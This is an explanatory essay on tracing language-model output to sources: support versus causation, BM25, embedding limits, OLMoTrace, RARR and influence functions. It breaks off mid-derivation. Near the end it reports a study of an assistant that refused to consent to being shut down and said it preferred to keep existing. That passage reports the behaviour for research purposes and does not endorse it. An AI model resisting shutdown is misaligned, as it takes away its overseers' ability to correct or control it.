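# Tracing a language model's text to its sources: retrieval that ignores the model and methods that depend on it

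## Two questions: what supports a text, and what caused it

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given some text, it computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, adds it to the end and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, of which a large model has billions. Training sets these weights using a huge collection of documents, the training corpus. At each step, the training program measures the loss, which is high when the model gave the actual text a low probability. For a text $y$ following a prompt $x$, the loss is $-\log p(y \mid x)$. The program then computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change with each weight, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Only the weights remain when training ends, and they contain no record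 of how each document changed them.

A language model's text comes with no record of its sources. A reader may want a document to check a sentence against, and a developer may want to find the training document that caused a mistake. Researchers call both searches attribution. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) objected that the word covered two fields with separate methods, one that finds citations for a model's claims and another that finds the training examples behind its behaviour. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) report this objection in a footnote to *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, but deliberately use "attribution" broadly, for any acknowledgment that a model in some way used a work.

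A page can support a sentence without having caused a model to write it. Suppose two models both write that Carleton College is in the USA. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) includes this fact in its test questions. Both models were trained on the same corpus, in which exactly one page gives the college's address, in Northfield, Minnesota, USA. The first model learned the fact from that page. If its developers retrained it without the page, it would name some other country, or none. The second model learned nothing usable from the page. The college's name makes "USA" likely, because the corpus holds thousands of documents about other places called Something College, and most of those places are American. If its developers retrained this model without the address page, it would still write the same sentence.

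Anyone checking the sentence needs the address page in both cases. The page is a supporting source because its content backs up the statement, regardless of who or what wrote it. A contributing source is a training document without which the model would have behaved differently, and the page is one only for the first model. The second model's sentence results from various documents that never mention Carleton. This difference also affects other sentences. Carleton University is in Ottawa, but a model that relies on the name would quite likely put it in the USA as well.

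Guessing of this kind probably happens in real models. Chang and colleagues asked a model with 8 billion weights where a man named Alemayehu Shumye died, and it correctly answered Addis Ababa. They then ranked the training passages by how strongly each seemed to push the model towards that answer. The top-ranked passage was a biography of a different Alemayehu, a political scientist in California. They suggest that a model with no knowledge of a person may fall back on associations between names and nationalities. The ranking is an estimate from gradients, and they did not retrain the model without the biography, so the result suggests that the model guessed but does not prove it.

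### Units, documents and evaluators

For both tasks, Worledge and colleagues define an attribution as a piece of a model's output paired with a document. Deciding which pairs count requires choosing what the pieces are, where to look for documents, and how to score a pair.

They call the piece of text the attributable unit and write it $z = (x, y, i, j)$: the prompt, the output, and the positions at which the piece begins and ends. In their running example the prompt asks for the diameter of the moon, the output is "3,475 kilometers", and the unit is the whole output. The prompt belongs in the definition because "3,475 kilometers" on its own claims nothing. A sentence with several clauses can yield several units, so that no single document has to back up all of it. The documents come from an attribution domain $D$, which might be Wikipedia, the open web or the training corpus. Finally an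 evaluator $v$ gives each unit and document a score, and the attributions are all the pairs that reach some cutoff $\alpha$:

$$\mathcal{A} = \{(z, s) : z \in Z,\ s \in D,\ v(z, s) \geq \alpha\}$$

Here $Z$ is the set of units and $s$ is a single document. Support and causation differ almost entirely in the choice of $v$.

A corroborative evaluator compares the content of the unit with that of the document and returns 1 or 0. Exact match is the strictest about wording and returns 1 if the document contains the unit word for word. A paraphrase evaluator returns 1 if the document contains a passage that is true under the same conditions as the unit, even if the wording differs. Entailment is a weaker requirement, since the unit only has to follow from the document, which may contain further claims.

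These standards can give different results. A page with the line "It is a myth that Carleton College is in the USA" contains the sentence word for word but contradicts it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a system that finds verbatim overlaps between a model's output and its training data, and they warn users against reading the matches as supporting evidence. Entailment can depend on what the judge knows. A page that places the college in "Northfield, Minnesota" without naming a country entails the sentence only for a judge who knows that Minnesota is an American state, and Worledge and colleagues note that people and automated judges may bring different background knowledge to the same text. A claim of support therefore needs a stated standard. None of these standards refers to a model, so the same documents would support the same output if another model produced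 it.

A contributive evaluator is defined in terms of the model. It accepts only training documents, and it compares the actual model $M_D$ with a counterfactual model $M_{D \setminus s}$ trained without the document $s$. Worledge and colleagues describe two ways to make the comparison. One measures how much the loss on the output would differ. The other uses the output the counterfactual model would write, and counts $s$ as a contribution if that output no longer supports the original.

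The two measures can disagree. Say a model gives "USA" a probability of 0.9, and would give it 0.6 after training without a certain page. The loss rises from about 0.11 to 0.51, so the page contributed by the first measure. But if the model always writes its most probable answer, it still writes "USA", and the page did not contribute by the second measure. In the moon example, a counterfactual answer of "At least 3,000 kilometers" would make the missing document a contributing source, whereas "3,475,000 meters" would not, since the meaning is unchanged. This result depends on using entailment to test whether the outputs agree. Under exact match, both answers would count as changes. Comparing outputs therefore involves a judgement about support, which may be why the methods that Worledge and colleagues surveyed use the loss; in 2023 they knew of none for large language models that used the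 meaning.

In the notation of Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, the influence of a document is

$$\mathrm{Inf}(s) = m(\theta^*(D)) - m(\theta^*(D \setminus s))$$

where $\theta^*(D)$ stands for the weights that training on $D$ produces and $m$ is whatever one chooses to measure, such as the loss on the Carleton sentence. This is the leave-one-out effect. It looks definite, and there are two difficulties with it.

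If five pages in the corpus give the college's address, removing any one of them may change nothing, because the model can still learn the address from the other four. Each page then has an effect near zero, even though the model learned the address from the five together. The definition can be extended to groups of pages, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues do, but then somebody has to choose the groups. The single-page example avoids this problem by assuming that only one page gives the address, but in real corpora several pages often give the same fact.

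The other difficulty is chance. Training starts from random weights and takes the documents in random batches, so two runs on an identical corpus give two different models, and "the model without the page" describes a whole range of possible models. Researchers who care about one particular model can compare its loss with an average over retrained ones. In the form that Worledge and colleagues give, with $L$ for the loss, that is

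$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta_{D \setminus s})\right] - L(\theta_D)$$

with the average taken only on the counterfactual side. Those who care about a corpus, whatever model comes out of it, average both sides. Mlodozeniec and colleagues go further and compare the full spread of outcomes with and without the document, since a document can make the results of training much more or less variable while hardly moving their average. "What caused this output?" is thus a question about one run or about a distribution of runs, and the answers may differ.

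Where a document is stored does not determine whether it supports a text or caused it. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods partly by location, linking training data to causal attribution and external data mainly to validation. The Carleton page is in the training corpus of both models and supports the sentence in both cases, but it caused the sentence in only one. A document can also cause a text through the prompt rather than through training, if a system puts it there. Wührl and colleagues count this as a second way data shape what a model writes. Retraining the model without the document would not detect this influence.

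### Why search alone cannot establish a cause

With these definitions the case against reading causes off a search can be put in a few steps.

1. Support is a relation between two texts. For a given standard of support, whether a document supports a statement stays the same whichever model wrote the statement.
2. Causation by training is a relation between a document and a training run. Two models can write the same statement although the document contributed to it in one run and had no effect in the other.
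3. A model-independent method gives the same answer for the same text and corpus, whichever model produced the text.
4. Therefore no model-independent method can in general establish which documents caused a model's output. For two models like those in step 2, it must be wrong about at least one.

The conclusion follows without the first step. That step is included to explain why ignoring the model is harmless when the question is what supports a text, because support does not depend on the model.

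Limiting the search to the model's own training data helps identify causes by ruling out documents the model wasn't trained on. But the two Carleton models share a corpus, so the search still returns the address page for both.

If any step is doubtful, it is step 2, that models with the same corpus can differ in what they take from it. Chang and colleagues trained three models of different sizes on the same 365 million web passages, going through the passages twice for each model. On prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:", the smallest model completed 16.3 percent correctly and the largest 32.4 percent. Evidently the largest model learned some facts that the smallest did not learn from the same pages. For larger models, the passages that their method ranked as most influential stated the relevant fact more often, which suggests (again by estimate) that smaller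 models rely more on indirect hints.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) found that many tests of model explanations rely on a rival assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method is at fault if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. Applied to one sentence at a time, the assumption would count the correct answer in the Carleton case as an error. It is safer when applied to everything the models might write, because the two models presumably write different things about Carleton University. Even then, it is about how models reason, and two models can learn the same reasoning from different documents. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the assumption without judging whether it is right.

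The conclusion has precedents outside text generation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) studied methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model, and found that some of them depended on neither the model nor its training data. It compared these to edge detection, which needs no model and so cannot explain one. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) applied the point to training examples and made it a minimum requirement that "any valid relevance metric should be model-dependent". Plain similarity between inputs cannot meet this requirement because it ranks the training examples identically for a trained model and for one with random weights.

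### What the argument leaves open

Step 4 holds only "in general" because a method that cannot tell two models apart is still right about both whenever the causes coincide. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, made this objection to Adebayo and colleagues. In a picture of a single handwritten digit, the digit is the right thing to highlight for a trained model and may well be right for an untrained one too, so similar highlights don't prove that the method is bad. When they built tasks in which the right answers had to differ, one of the methods that had failed the earlier test gave different answers. They agree that nobody should explain a model with a method that is independent of it, but their criticism means that identical answers for two models are not by themselves a mistake.

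Search can therefore provide a good guess about what caused a text. Liu and colleagues' system retrieves documents that share wording with the model's output, on the heuristic that such documents are likely to have influenced it, but they tell users not to treat a match as a cause. The guess is strongest for long, unusual passages. If a model writes out two hundred words of an obscure essay that is in its training corpus, hardly anyone would think it a coincidence. That inference also depends on the belief that models do not compose such passages independently, and it does not identify which of several copies the model learned from, so Worledge and colleagues require both an exact match and a high influence before calling an output memorised. The guess is weaker for shorter and more ordinary statements, and how much weaker has to be tested. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark of attribution methods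 on practical tasks, found that no method was best throughout and that simple baselines from outside attribution were sometimes good enough.

A method that uses the model is model-dependent, but it is faithful only if it correctly identifies what produced that model's output. Some methods do not aim to identify causes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) ranks training documents by how similar their encodings inside the model are to that of an output, and explicitly makes no claim that the documents influenced the output. Other methods use the model's internals, yet their results can depend surprisingly little on the model. When Hanawa and colleagues compared examples by the activity in all of a network's hidden layers, the rankings failed their test of dependence on the model.

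Influence functions, which use gradients and curvature to estimate how the loss would change if a training example had more or less weight, passed that test. They averaged only 0.37 out of 1 on a second test, which required the top-ranked example to belong to the same class as the input. The second test measures whether an explanation looks sensible to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg call this plausibility and want researchers to keep it strictly separate from faithfulness. An odd-looking training example may still be a real cause, as the wrong Alemayehu may have been.

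A better way to check such a method is to define what it should estimate, for instance the effect of retraining without a document, and then assess how closely it approximates that target. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) draws this lesson from earlier work. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be faithful everywhere, because an explanation always omits part of what it explains, and they prefer to assess how faithful a method is on particular models and inputs. For training documents, the natural comparison is a model retrained without them, but Chang and colleagues call this intractable for full-scale pretraining.

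## Finding supporting sources without the model

A reader who only wants to check a sentence can use retrieval, the search for documents that match a text. Retrieval doesn't require retraining the model for every document that might have influenced it, which is infeasible for a large model.

A search needs only the text, so it works on models whose developers keep the weights and training data secret, and on text that a person wrote. It can also find sources outside the training data. Worledge and colleagues give the example of a legal document that has to follow local law. The sources that confirm it may not be in the training data, and they can't be if the law changed after training ended. A search usually takes seconds or less, and readers can check the result by opening the page. Influence methods are much less useful to readers. For example, a biography of the wrong Alemayehu may be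 informative about the model, but it doesn't help a reader find out where Alemayehu Shumye died.

However, retrieval doesn't explain why the model wrote a sentence. Worledge and colleagues point out that if the sentence is false, retrieval gives a developer little help in correcting the model.

The methods below are model-independent, meaning that they don't use the model that wrote the text. Several do use another neural network to compare or judge texts.

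### Ranking by shared words

Counting the words that a document shares with a query doesn't work well, because nearly every English document contains "is", "in" and "the". BM25, a ranking formula from the 1990s that search engines still use widely, gives rare words more weight. For a query $Q$ with the words $q_1, \dots, q_m$, the score of a document $D$, in the form that *Understanding Scanned Receipts* (2020) gives for the search library Lucene, is

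$$\text{score}(D,Q)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{IDF}(q_i)\cdot\frac{f(q_i,D)\,(k_1+1)}{f(q_i,D)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

Here $f(q_i,D)$ is the number of times the word occurs in the document, $|D|$ is the document's length and avgdl is the average length in the collection. The numbers $k_1$ and $b$ are settings, commonly 1.2 and 0.75. IDF, the inverse document frequency, measures rarity. For a word that occurs in $n$ of $N$ documents it is

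$$\mathrm{IDF}=\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n+0.5}{n+0.5}\right)$$

If a collection of 1,000 documents has "Carleton" in 2 of them and "college" in 100, a search for those two words gives "Carleton" a rarity weight of $\ln(1+998.5/2.5)\approx 5.99$ and "college" a rarity weight of $\ln(1+900.5/100.5)\approx 2.30$. In a document of average length, the fraction for a word that occurs once is $2.2/2.2=1$, so a document with each word once scores about 8.3. A document of the same length that contains "college" three times but does not contain "Carleton" has a fraction of $6.6/4.2\approx 1.57$ for "college" and scores about 3.6.

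Each further occurrence of a word adds less than the one before, and the fraction never reaches $k_1+1$. A document that repeated "college" a thousand times would score no more than about 5.1 for it, less than for a single "Carleton". The setting $b$ controls how strongly BM25 penalises long documents. The penalty is partial because a document may be long through wordiness, in which case the extra occurrences mean little, or because it covers more material. With $b=0.75$, a document twice as long as average that has each word once scores about 5.9 instead of 8.3. Some versions of the formula omit the factor $k_1+1$ from the numerator, which lowers every score in the same proportion and leaves the ranking unchanged.

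BM25 needs no training, and it is fast because most words are missing from most documents and contribute nothing to their scores. A program can compute the other contributions in advance and add them up when a query arrives. *BM25S* (Lù, 2024) did this and answered about 42 queries a second on one standard set of questions, while an older Python program took ten seconds per query. A reader can also break a score down by word and see, for example, that "Carleton" contributed the most.

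The formula does not account for meaning. A page that puts the college in "Northfield, Minnesota" gets no credit for "USA", while one that calls the claim a myth still gets full credit. Programs can reduce words to their stems so that "colleges" matches "college". Lù found that this raised the average quality of the rankings from 38.4 to 39.7 on a scale of 100, but it does not help with synonyms. When several pages give the address in similar words, their scores will be nearly equal, and small differences will depend more on length and repetition than on which page is the most trustworthy.

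### Comparing meanings with an outside model

An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. Training moves the vectors of related texts closer together, so "Northfield, Minnesota" can end up near "USA" even though they share no words. The search system computes a vector for every document in advance. For each query, it computes another vector, multiplies it number by number with each document's vector, and adds up the products. It then returns the documents with the highest totals.

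Comparing embeddings deals with much of the paraphrase problem, but the reader can no longer see how much each word contributed to the score, since no single number in the vector stands for "Carleton". Closeness is also a poor measure of support. An embedding model will probably place "Carleton College is in the USA" close to "Carleton College is in Canada", because the two sentences have the same subject and nearly the same words. The search may then return a page that contradicts the statement it was supposed to support.

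Having only one vector per document causes a further problem, which is that some sets of documents become impossible to return. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a limit. Suppose that there are $n$ documents and that, for every possible set of $k$ of them, some query should return precisely that set. Suppose also that each document in the set must outscore each one outside it by at least $2\gamma$. If all vectors have length 1 and consist of $d$ numbers, then

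$$\binom{n}{k}\le\left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{d}$$

To prove this, take two different sets of the same size. Each contains a document that the other lacks, so the queries for the two sets must rank this pair of documents in opposite orders, each by a clear margin. Because of this margin, the query vectors are at least $2\gamma$ apart, so balls of radius $\gamma$ around them don't overlap. All these balls lie inside one ball of radius $1+\gamma$, and comparing volumes shows that at most $((1+\gamma)/\gamma)^d$ of them fit. Each set has its own ball, so this is also an upper bound on the number of sets.

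With $\gamma=0.1$, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly standard, a billion documents and sets of 100 require vectors of at least 713 numbers, and sets of 1,000 require at least 6,177. Most web search systems use fewer than 1,000 numbers, and the largest embeddings in research have about 4,096. The true requirements are presumably higher than the formula's minimums. For pairs drawn from 100 documents, the formula gives a minimum of 4 numbers, but the researchers needed more than 18 even when they adjusted the vectors directly to fit the right answers, without having to represent any language.

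The theorem doesn't show that a search for supporting sources will fail, because nobody needs every possible set of a thousand pages out of a billion. But a page usually states many facts, and each fact groups it with different pages. The page with Carleton's address may belong with one set of pages on the college's location and with another on its founding, and a single vector has to serve both searches. Weller and colleagues built a simple test of this from texts about what people like, with questions such as who likes apples. Every pair of documents in the test is the right answer to some question. Even leading embedding models failed it. One alternative they suggest is having a model read the query and the document together, which is much slower because the model can't process the documents in advance.

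### Searching the training corpus word for word

OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in 2025, searches a model's training data for exact matches to wording in the model's output. For Ai2's OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, that data consists of 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. OLMoTrace lacks one of the advantages of retrieval because it requires the full training corpus, which few developers publish. It is still model-independent because it never uses the model itself.

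A program can't read trillions of tokens for every answer, so it needs an index. OLMoTrace uses a suffix array, which *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) had adapted to corpora of this size. The paper's example is the string "aabaca". A suffix is everything from some position to the end, so this string has six suffixes. In alphabetical order they are "a", "aabaca", "abaca", "aca", "baca" and "ca". The suffix array lists the positions where they begin, which, counting from 0, are 5, 0, 1, 3, 2, 4. Suffixes with the same beginning are next to each other in this list. To count the letter "a", a program finds the first and last entries that begin with it and counts the entries from one to the other, which gives four. It can find each by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search, which takes only about forty steps even with trillions of tokens. Infini-gram took less than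 20 milliseconds on average to count a phrase in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens.

The index also helps when the text isn't in the corpus. Suppose a model wrote "acb". In the sorted list it would fall between "aca" and "baca", and the suffix that shares the longest beginning with it has to be one of these two neighbours. "Aca" shares two letters and "baca" none, so the longest match is "ac". A single lookup is therefore enough to find the longest match from any given position. Liu and colleagues built OLMoTrace on this trick, and it works in five steps:

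1. Starting from every token of the answer, OLMoTrace finds the longest stretch of words that occurs verbatim in the corpus. Stretches may not begin or end in the middle of a word or run on past the end of a sentence or line. It drops any stretch that lies inside a longer one.
2. For each remaining stretch it multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in the corpus, and it keeps the stretches with the lowest products. The number it keeps is 5 percent of the number of tokens in the answer, so 23 for an answer of 458 tokens.
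3. It retrieves up to ten passages that contain each stretch. If the corpus has more than ten, it picks ten at random.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and passages that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by BM25, using the user's prompt and the whole answer as the query and treating the retrieved documents as the collection.

The product in step 2 favours stretches with rare words as well as long ones. Four tokens that each make up 1 percent of the corpus give $10^{-8}$. Two tokens that each make up a thousandth of a percent give $10^{-10}$, so the shorter stretch ranks higher. In an earlier version, Liu and colleagues kept the longest stretches, but these led to less relevant documents.

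On 98 conversations, with answers that averaged 458 tokens, the search took 4.46 seconds on average. A language model judged 63 percent of the top-ranked documents relevant, but it graded them on topic. A document on the right subject counted as relevant even if its context was slightly different, and such a document may well support nothing in the answer.

Exact search is the most vulnerable of these methods to paraphrase, because changing one word breaks the match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this on program code with renamed variables and functions, a change that doesn't affect what the program does. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of 7 tokens, since these rarely contained a renamed item. Longer quotations normally make a source easier to identify, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens the renamed items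 cut the text into short pieces that many programs share, and the true source no longer came first. On these longer snippets, the rival led by 30 to 45 points in mean reciprocal rank, a measure that gives 100 if the true source always ranks first and 50 if it always ranks second. SoftMatcha 2, a search system mentioned in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026), tolerates inserted, deleted and replaced words, so it might cope better.

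### What a match in the training corpus shows

OLMoTrace falls between looking for support and looking for causes. Unlike a web search, it establishes that a document was in the training data, as it must have been to cause a sentence through training. The document still may not be a cause, because the model may have learned the wording elsewhere or assembled it from common English phrasing. A document can also cause a sentence without sharing its wording, as the second Carleton model shows.

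A match is weaker evidence of influence if similar matches often occur by chance, and human-written text gives some idea of how often they do. Liu and colleagues also used Infini-gram to compare human-written documents with a separate corpus of 360 billion tokens, after removing documents from the corpus that overlapped heavily with the ones they were testing. At a typical point in a document, the last six tokens also appeared in the corpus in the same order, even though the writers hadn't learned their phrases from it. OLMo-2's training corpus is almost thirteen times as large, so longer accidental matches should be common there.

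Whole sentences can match as well. Barmina and colleagues took 2,000 everyday English sentences from Tatoeba, a collection written by volunteers, and found 826 of them in full in the training data of a newer Ai2 model. Some of those matches may be copies of Tatoeba itself, but it is unlikely that most are. OLMoTrace filters out many such matches by favoring rare words, but it always keeps about the same share of stretches, so an answer made up only of common phrases still gets highlights.

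Common phrases create another difficulty because many documents match them equally well. In one of Liu and colleagues' demonstrations, an OLMo model wrote a Tolkien-style story containing the words "I'm going on an adventure", which OLMoTrace matched to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. That page may have been the source, but the phrase surely occurs on many others, and OLMoTrace shows at most ten, picked at random. Barmina and colleagues rebuilt the matching procedure because, they write, Ai2 had published only a wrapper for the search engine. They tested their version on 360 passages copied from training documents, and it found the original document for 357. The other three passages each occurred in more than ten documents, and the random sample didn't include the original. Any document containing the same passage supports a statement equally well, but the match doesn't show which copy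 influenced the model, or whether they all did.

Ai2's researchers are careful about causation when asked directly, but their examples sometimes go further. When the tool came out, Hanna Hajishirzi told the technology news site GeekWire, "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause, but intuitively, it makes sense." In one example, Anthropic had traced how its model Claude adds 36 and 59 to complicated processes inside the model. Ai2 then found the problem, with its answer of 95, several times in its own training data, and GeekWire reported that a model may well have repeated an answer from its training data.

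That is possible, but the evidence is weak. Ai2 searched its own corpus, and Claude's training data may differ. More importantly, finding the sum in the corpus doesn't show that the model memorised it, because a model that can add would also write 95. Testing the model on sums missing from its training data would help tell the two apart. Anthropic studied the model's internals, while Ai2 searched only the corpus, so a match doesn't contradict Anthropic's account.

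Retraining provides stronger evidence. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion weights and collected 50-token passages that a model could finish word for word from the first 25 tokens. They deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still finished about 40 percent of the passages, so the exact matches that a verbatim search would show a user were not necessary for producing them. Usually, the corpus still held near-duplicates or shorter overlapping pieces, or the passage followed a pattern, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen the passage.

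The experiment can also be read as support for the search, because the other 60 percent or so did disappear. This suggests that the exact copies together mattered for them, though some may have disappeared by chance. When the researchers also deleted passages that matched only in part, the share that survived fell to about 1 percent. Long verbatim output therefore nearly always depended on something similar in the corpus, though often not on an exact copy. OLMoTrace is likely to miss these near-duplicates because it keeps only the longest match from each position, so a page with a slightly shorter match drops out. Finding no match proves even less. With specially constructed training sets, the same researchers got models to complete passages when the data did not contain even fairly short pieces of them.

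Finally, verbatim search may match words that nobody wants to explain. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on OLMo-2-32B's answers to moral questions, which contained reasoning, a decision and an explanation. Overlap with the training text was low overall. Of the tokens that did match, 86 percent were in the reasoning, 12 percent in the explanation and only about 1 percent in the decision. The decision's share would be small in any case because a decision takes few words, but searching for a verdict of a word or two would also be of little use because it occurs in millions of documents. Verbatim search therefore gives a developer very little help in finding out why the model judged an action wrong.

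### Searching the web after the answer is written

Searching the web instead of the training data gives up any claim about what caused the text, but it serves the reader better. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system of this kind, which works on the output of any text generator. It first has a language model write questions about the passage. One example is a passage about the nose, with the claim that the nostrils take turns, switching about every 45 minutes during sleep. One of the questions is how often they switch.

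RARR sends each question to Google Search, takes five web pages, cuts them into overlapping four-sentence snippets and keeps the snippet that a separate model rates as most relevant to the question. The language model then compares the answers implied by the passage and the snippet. If they disagree, it edits the passage to fit the snippet while changing as little as it can. After the last question, RARR returns the edited passage with a report of at most five snippets, chosen to cover the questions as well as possible.

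To measure support automatically, Gao and colleagues use a model of natural language inference (NLI), which estimates the probability that one text entails another. For a passage $y$ and a set of snippets $A$, the score is

$$\mathrm{Attr}(y,A)=\operatorname*{avg}_{s\in y}\;\max_{e\in A}\;\mathrm{NLI}(e,s)$$

Each sentence $s$ gets the score of the snippet $e$ that supports it best, and the passage gets the average of its sentences' scores. If the best scores for two sentences are 0.9 and 0.1, the passage scores 0.5. Support is a stricter requirement than similarity. A page that puts Carleton College in Canada should score close to 0 as evidence that the college is in the USA, even if the page's embedding is close to the sentence's. But the formula scores each snippet separately, so it can miss support that is spread across several. If one page says that the college is in Northfield, Minnesota,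 and another says that Minnesota is an American state, the two together entail the sentence, but the sentence may still get a low score.

Gao and colleagues note that an editor could achieve perfect support by replacing the whole passage with text from a web page and citing that page. They therefore also score how much of the original survives. The score is zero if human judges find that the edit changed what the passage was meant to say. Otherwise, it falls as more characters are changed.

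The passage about the nose shows how hard it can be to judge support. The snippet reports a small study in which the nostrils switched about every two hours on average. RARR's instructions to the language model use this snippet in an example correction, which changes the passage to say that the nostrils switch about every two hours during sleep. But the snippet doesn't mention sleep. It neither contradicts the original figure nor, strictly speaking, supports the new one. If people can overlook this when writing a demonstration, a language model that imitates the demonstration may too.

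Google's Gemini app has a related feature called "double-check response". Liu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it highlights parts of the answer and shows similar results from Google Search. Because those results come from the current web, they can cover events after the model's training ended. But as they describe it, the feature shows similar results, and readers still have to judge whether a result supports the highlighted text.

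### False statements

Any method that ranks documents will put one first, even if none of them supports the statement. If a model wrongly writes that Carleton College is in Canada, BM25 and embeddings will still return pages, probably about the college and about Carleton University in Ottawa. A hurried reader could mistake the Ottawa page for confirmation. An entailment check has the advantage that it can reject every candidate, but it is hard to know why none passed. The statement may be false, or it may be true but missing from the pages searched, or present there in words that the search failed to connect with it.

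Sometimes a page supports a false statement. Verbatim search of the training data is especially likely to find such pages, because if the model copied an error from a page, the search will match its output to that page. Jiacheng Liu, OLMoTrace's lead researcher, told GeekWire that some documents in the training data "just contain wrong things" and "ended up misleading the model". A match can't prove that a document misled the model, but it gives a developer a useful lead. A reader who sees the same match may become more confident in the falsehood. Perhaps for this reason, when Liu and colleagues demonstrate fact-checking with a sentence about Seattle's Space Needle, they advise users to open the original web page and consider the context and the site's reliability.

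A web search with an entailment check has the same weakness, because a claim can follow from a source that is wrong. For this reason, Gao and colleagues mostly avoid calling their system, RARR, fact-checking. If a passage is right and the retrieved page is wrong, RARR can even introduce an error by editing the passage to agree with the page. Gao and colleagues write that they want evidence from trusted sources such as encyclopedias, but RARR takes its pages from an ordinary Google search and scores snippets by how well they fit the question, not by who published them. A hospital or a law firm could restrict the search to sources it already trusts. In the notation introduced earlier, this means choosing the domain $D$ before the search begins.

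## Estimating which training data caused an output

Searching only trusted sources can show that a model's statement is wrong, but something in the training data still made the model likely to write it.

Chang and colleagues' largest model completed "Présent is in the following language:" with "English", where the answer key had French. They ranked the training passages by their estimated influence on this answer, and the third was a web page with many copies of a notice that an entry is only available in certain languages, including English. The page has nothing to do with Présent, but it may have helped teach the model that "English" is a likely answer when a text is about languages. Correct answers can come about in a similar way. For "Disneyland is named after:", the top passage was about Gerlaw City, which is named after Robert Gerlaw.

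Among 1,592 answers that didn't match the answer key, only 28.5 percent had a passage in the top ten that stated the model's answer, and many of these answers were actually correct. For example, the key listed Ricky Gervais as a comedian, while the model called him an actor. Most of the other passages matched only part of the question, such as one of the names, which suggests that the model was guessing.

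Some outputs don't state anything that a document could support. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) examined an AI assistant's reply to a user who asked it to consent to being shut down. The assistant refused and wrote that it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 52 billion weights, the passage with the highest estimated influence on the reply was a science-fiction scene in which a lonely ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay. Another high-ranking passage described a man close to death in a desert. For a model with 810 million weights, the top 20 passages had little in common with the reply beyond short strings of words. One was a news report about a government with "no right to continue existing".

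A word search would have returned the same passages for both models, and probably not the science fiction. Grosse and colleagues wanted to know whether such replies come from imitation or from something more like planning, and the answer depends on the model and what it learned. They interpreted their rankings as a sign of imitation. This evidence is indirect because the rankings are estimates and cover only part of the training corpus. The rankings also describe the pretrained model, while the assistant that refused had been trained further.

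### Retraining without a document

To rank a whole corpus by the leave-one-out effect, a developer would have to retrain the model once for every document. Even at a thousand dollars a run, doing this for the 365 million passages in Chang and colleagues' corpus would cost 365 billion dollars. Grosse and colleagues put the cost of pretraining a single large model in the millions. One retrained model per document also isn't enough to separate the document's effect from chance differences between runs.

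Researchers can reduce the number of training runs by training on many random subsets of the corpus and fitting a formula that predicts the output from which documents were present. Chang and colleagues credit such methods with some of the best results, but rule them out for large language models because even one pretraining run is expensive. The alternative is to use the one existing model to estimate how it would have turned out with different training data.

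### The influence function

Influence functions come from 1970s statistics, and Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. They estimate the effect of deleting a document from the training data by calculating how fast the model would change if the document had slightly less weight in training, then extrapolating to full deletion. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) gives the full derivation.

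Let the training documents be $s_1,\dots,s_n$, let $\theta$ be the model's weights, and let $L(s,\theta)$ be the loss on a document $s$. Assume that training finds the weights $\theta^*$ with the lowest average loss

$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(s_i,\theta)$$

1. Choose a document $s$ and add the term $\epsilon L(s,\theta)$ to the average. Write $\theta(\epsilon)$ for the weights that minimise the new total. With $\epsilon=0$ nothing has changed, so $\theta(0)=\theta^*$. With $\epsilon=-1/n$ the new term cancels the document's own share of the average, which amounts to deleting the document.

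2. At a minimum the gradient is zero:
$$\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon))+\epsilon\,\nabla L(s,\theta(\epsilon))=0$$

3. This holds for every small $\epsilon$, so the left side doesn't change as $\epsilon$ changes. Its derivative at $\epsilon=0$ is therefore zero as well:
$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}+\nabla L(s,\theta^*)=0$$
Here $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of $J$. It describes the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the slope changes as the weights move.

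4. Solving for the movement of the weights gives
$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(s,\theta^*)$$

5. Let $q$ be the query, which is the prompt and output to be explained. By the chain rule, its loss changes at the rate
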